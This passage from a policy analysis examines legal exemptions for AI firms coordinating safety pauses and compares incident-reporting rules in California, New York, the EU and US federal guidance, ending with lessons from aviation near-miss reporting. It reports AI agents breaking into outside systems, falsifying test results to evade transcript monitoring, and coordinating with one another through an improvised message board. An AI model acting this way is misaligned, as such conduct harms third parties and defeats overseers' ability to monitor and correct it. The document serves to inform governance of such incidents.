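The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. Mondaq points out that neither stops private plaintiffs from suing, although guidance tells companies how an agency intends to enforce the law and courts may find it persuasive. SBS reported that paying subscribers filed a class action on 20 September over the leaders' public support for slowing down. Even if officials are right that safety cooperation is legal, companies may avoid it for fear of having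 to prove so in court.

### The proposed exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed to settle part of this by law. In July 2026 they submitted an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment covers dangers including AI that substantially helps someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, AI that escapes the control of those responsible for it, and the theft of models by hostile states.

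The amendment would create two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about these dangers in good faith. The second would let them exchange information to coordinate a delay in releasing, training or using AI, if they first notified the Attorney General in writing of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. This version therefore covers the pace of development as well as threat data, although its sponsors call the proposal narrow.

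Firms A and B could use the second exemption for their joint pause. They would have to give notice but would not need approval, so they could act quickly. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The wording protects the exchange of information and assistance, but it is less clear whether it would protect a binding contract that penalized a firm for resuming early. Based on the earlier arithmetic, the firms seem to need something like that contract, because hearing each other's plans is of little use if either can abandon them freely.

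A company relying on the exemption in court would also have to prove that it had probably acted in good faith, and that no more than an insubstantial part of what it shared served another purpose. A recipient would need internal controls to stop its staff from using the information for anything else. A few remarks about Firm A's sales plans in its warning could put the exemption at risk.

The government would keep the notice of a joint delay from the public. This would protect details that could help attackers, but it would also prevent customers and smaller rivals from judging whether a pause was about safety. The amendment doesn't let the government release even the scope of the restriction, so the public would have to rely on the firms to announce the pause and its length.

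Banks and Schiff introduced a separate bill ten days later. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and doesn't mention delaying a release in its list of key provisions. Google and several AI safety groups supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argued that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

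The proposal's progress through Congress is hard to follow. The senators submitted the amendment on 13 July, and the Senate set it aside for possible later debate. The next day a 50 to 46 vote to begin debate on the defence bill fell short of the required majority. On 22 July the House passed its own version of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In September a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the Banks and Schiff legislation had gone into the defence bill, NDTV Profit reported. Gold (2026) likewise wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, although the article's headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, refers only to an attempt.

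Neither report establishes that the exemption survived the final negotiations between the House and the Senate. As of 4 December, congressional leaders hadn't released the final text. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland named three measures on chip exports that they had agreed to include and did not mention the exemption. A news story about chips could easily leave it out, so the omission doesn't show that it was dropped. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the exemption has a good chance of becoming law if it is in the final text.

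Until then, Firms A and B should submit a standing plan for a pause to the Justice Department before either gets an alarming test result. If the review starts only after such a result, it could take longer than the firms can safely wait.

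## Reporting incidents to governments

Firms can choose whether to warn each other about incidents, but governments can require them to report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company notified the European authorities. California also had a reporting law, but officials there said the attack did not meet its threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, uses the attack to argue that such laws miss events other developers could learn from.

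### What must be reported, and to whom

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already impose reporting duties on the developers of the most capable models. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are voluntary.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code | NIST, NSA and CISA practices |
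|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as an incident** | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits |
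| **Near misses** | No, apart from some deception | No, apart from some deception | Not by themselves | Yes |
| **Internal testing** | Yes, if the event meets the threshold | Yes, if the event meets the threshold | Yes under the code, but less clearly for models never sold | Yes, this is the main subject |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". The code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None for voluntary reports |
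| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA, plus anyone the law requires |
| **What others receive** | Other parts of government may get the report. The legislature and governor get an anonymised annual summary | An annual report | No routine sharing with other developers | Lessons for business partners, and details for the public where appropriate |

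An incident report to California can be very short. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report later. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public use the same confidential portal. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a report from a victim such as Hugging Face could go unread.

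The bill text that the New York State Senate published in 2025 covered specified events, including some autonomous behaviour by a model, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could have covered a near miss, but later amendments brought the law's definition close to California's.

The federal practices use the broadest definition of the four. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of their examples of control incidents, including unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions on a web page. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a company whose server an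 agent breaks into is harmed either way.

NIST had earlier outlined a wider category of incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and included both criminal misuse and malfunctions in the second group. A government could reasonably want reports of all of these, though perhaps through different offices.

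The voluntary practices could also acquire legal force in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and would violate state law if it failed to do so after making that choice. The October practices would probably not qualify as they stand, because their voluntary reports have no deadline. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

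### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death or bodily injury. They are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so even a complete loss of control would not have met this requirement.

Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law, whose definitions are also on Counsel Stack, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one technology firm is unlikely to have caused nearly that much harm.

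The remaining kind of incident fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified results because they expected an automated check of their transcripts, and the test they were taking was about hacking, not deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no measure for that. Officials could therefore disagree about whether this was a few faked test results or hundreds of agents learning to evade oversight together.

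The narrow threshold was a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills as a state senator, considers the result a mistake. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well.

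### Federal plans in December 2026

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Writing in early November, Hoefer could report no details beyond that assignment. Developers still need to know which events count as incidents, whom to contact and whether the government will keep their reports confidential.

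Federal legislation is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists four kinds of incident much like California's but does not require that theft of weights or loss of control hurt someone, so the Hugging Face attack might have qualified. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

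The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

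NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and to examine the reporting and information-sharing needs for AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that the agency may write one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse and malfunction. This work is preparatory and doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

### Where the time goes

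A reporting deadline limits the notice delay but not the detection delay before it. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the detection delay was the longer of the two. A third delay, the learning delay, runs from notice until people elsewhere can use the information.

| Case | Detection delay | Notice delay | Learning delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, 26 to OpenAI's parliamentary hearing |
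| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | Two days to press coverage |
| Visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | At least four months from the May applications to public disclosure, counting all three delays |

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by another 12 days. Anthropic took nine days to report the Philadelphia tip, so California's 15-day deadline would have made no difference, but New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved six days.

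The deadline in SB 53 runs from discovery, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't look for incidents. This resembles Dye's model, in which a firm with bad news benefits because outsiders think it may know nothing. The monitoring duty OpenAI proposed would help by shortening the delay before detection, although a regulator would have to check that the monitoring was effective.

The visa case suggests that late detection can also allow an incident to recur. The model filed applications in May and again in August. Either nobody noticed the first batch, or somebody did and the company still failed to prevent the second.

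Victims can also lose evidence when reports are delayed. Services Australia received OpenAI's email 83 days after the breach, and the Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic after 81 days. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days could not have used them to check either company's account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, recommends that companies keep these logs longer and store them where agents can't alter them. The executive sells security services, but the two delays support his advice to keep logs longer.

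The learning delay is the hardest to measure, because a newspaper story doesn't show that another developer has fixed anything. The delay could be long under SB 53. The law allows officials to send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The reporting section doesn't require them to warn other developers. The anonymised summary comes out once a year from 1 January 2027, so a flaw reported just after one summary might not appear in the next for almost 12 months.

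### GovAI's seven recommendations

In the GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara proposes changes to every stage of this process. The table pairs each recommendation with an event it might have affected.

| GovAI's recommendation | A relevant event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | A spam check stopped the Philadelphia tip before an investigator read it |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Medicare breach happened in an internal test |
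| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack under terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face announced the attack without being able to name its source |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Those investigators lacked a small part of the agents' activity |
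| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI spent weeks checking facts before it wrote to Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen, and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents were communicating again about a day after hacking tests resumed |

Attribution deserves more attention than its place on the list suggests. If Firm A's test traffic came from registered network addresses, a victim could trace an intrusion to Firm A and report it without waiting for Firm A to notice. An agent might remove a label it controls, so the identifier would have to be in network equipment the agent can't access. Even that would fail if the agent attacked through someone else's computer.

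Extending reporting rules to internal testing, by contrast, would achieve little without a lower harm threshold. Incident reports under SB 53 must already state whether internal use was involved. The law still would not have required a report of the Medicare breach, because reading data on a government server injured nobody.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Such an agency could require access that outside evaluators now have to negotiate. But it would need staff who can read millions of tokens of agent transcripts, and such people are scarce.

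### The Forum's objections

In May, before the summer's incidents, the Frontier Model Forum warned that broad definitions of a reportable incident would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It wants near misses and other early warning signs to be shared mainly through voluntary exchanges.

The number of known incidents does not yet suggest that reports would overwhelm governments. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is probably more than 80. That is about eight to 20 a month, which a small office could read. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party.

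Near misses could be far more common. OpenAI said its review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million contained a near miss, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports. Nobody knows the real rate. A regulator could ask for individual reports when an agent reaches an outside system. When the developer's own controls stop the agent, the regulator could ask for monthly totals with a few detailed examples.

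Vagueness is a more serious problem. Competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a blocked attempt to reach the internet created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Almost anything an agent does with a password could cause harm, so it would count as an incident under this definition. A list of concrete triggers, such as using a credential nobody gave the agent, would leave less room for disagreement but would miss new kinds of failure.

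The Forum's objection to early deadlines applies only to laws that require the company to know the cause by then. SB 53 requires a plain statement within 15 days and allows corrections, and the EU code separates an initial report from later ones, so neither requires a finished analysis at the start. An early, incomplete warning can be useful. Australia's security team confirmed the vulnerability within days of reading an email that did not fully explain it.

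The Forum worries that reporting duties discourage voluntary sharing. To address this, legislators could specify that sending Firm B a warning never by itself creates a duty to report. But they should not exempt incidents just because a company has shared them, since Firm A could then avoid a mandatory report by telling its competitors about the incident first.

The Forum points out that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the means to respond, which applies to governments more than to companies. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for about 35 hours, and changing OpenAI's obligations would not have shortened the delay.

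### What aviation learned from near misses

Airlines once had a similar argument. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they were cleared to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

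The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes warnings and a searchable database. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

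NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Analysts screen them and study only some in depth, so they can still find the important ones despite the volume. The total doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and some people report mainly to protect themselves. It is also hard to separate the programme's effect on accidents from the effects of better aircraft, training and radar.

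Denmark provides a more direct test of legal protection. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, while promising to keep reports confidential and not to punish most honest mistakes. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a more serious category, rose from around 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from events that controllers would previously have left unreported.

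This supports GovAI's combination of mandatory near-miss reports and safe harbours. It also addresses part of the Forum's worry, since a duty to report did not stop people from speaking up once they had protection. It is less certain that the approach would work as well for AI, because controllers can measure the distance between two aircraft, while an AI near miss is partly a matter of opinion.

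The systems also differ in who reports. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but the duties in SB 53 fall on the company. In June, staff at OpenAI knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An engineer who disagreed with that advice might have told a neutral body about the board if one had accepted confidential reports from individuals. SB 53 does provide for reports from certain employees, but they go to the state, an arrangement closer to the FAA's failed programme than to the NASA programme that replaced it.

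### Candid reports as evidence in court

A useful incident report includes when the company noticed the problem, what its engineers knew and which safeguard failed. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The company's lawyers may therefore tell its engineers to write as little as possible.

California exempts incident reports from public records requests under state law. But the reporting section doesn't give developers immunity from lawsuits or stop a court from ordering them to hand over a report.

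The federal practices call for companies to share timelines and transcripts with victims, but don't address legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications with lawyers. National Law Review therefore advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This may make the investigation report privileged, but a company usually loses that protection if it gives the report to a government agency. A company following this advice could end up keeping its frank report private and sending the agency a blander one.

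*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* favours safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. An example illustrates why the two should be combined. Suppose an honest report would cost Firm A $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the firm hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that it is discovered anyway and Firm A pays the $10 million plus a penalty.

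| | Penalty needed to make reporting the cheaper choice |
|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 20% chance of discovery | More than $40 million |
| Safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | More than $15 million |
| Better logs and attribution raise the chance of discovery to 50% | More than $10 million |
| Both | Any penalty at all |

SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. In this example it would be far too small by itself, but enough if the state also offered a safe harbour and made hidden incidents easier to discover.

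The protection should cover only the report, so that a firm remains liable for the conduct it describes. Some American laws already work this way. Courts in civil damages cases may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of air crashes, but families can still sue airlines using other evidence. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents keeps required reports out of evidence but still lets courts use a company's ordinary records. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, Firm A could describe its mistake frankly to an agency, and a victim could still use Firm A's server logs to prove what happened.

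A broader safe harbour that covered the incident itself would remove much of the reason to prevent incidents. It would be especially hard to justify to outsiders such as Services Australia, which had no say in OpenAI's tests.

### Channels between governments

The Medicare breach crossed a border, and the company told the foreign government directly. Some incidents may be too sensitive for a company to report this way, for example if a US company's agent enters a Chinese military network and Chinese officials mistake it for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. Little is publicly known about how it operates, including which events should trigger a message and who must answer.

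Older channels show why those details matter. When a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing declined, even though the connection existed. On the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would have quickly noticed a technical failure.

A warning between rivals also has to be believable. In 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and states soon agreed on a convention requiring early notification of accidents that could affect other countries. A rogue agent may leave no such physical evidence for other countries to detect. If the United States told China that an intrusion was an accident, China would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions and logs,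 but those could reveal what an unreleased American model can do. The two governments could agree in advance on a small set of records to exchange, as Firms A and B might agree on the terms of a pause.

Friendly governments have begun by testing models together. The United States, Britain, Singapore and several others formed a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises added more languages and, in 2025, tests of agents. This work makes it easier for one government to interpret another's evaluation, but it doesn't require any institute to share information about incidents.

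It does give the institutes' staff a reason to know one another. If OpenAI had sent a copy of its Medicare warning to the American institute, and the law had allowed that institute to pass it on, the Australian institute could have received it in much less than nine days.
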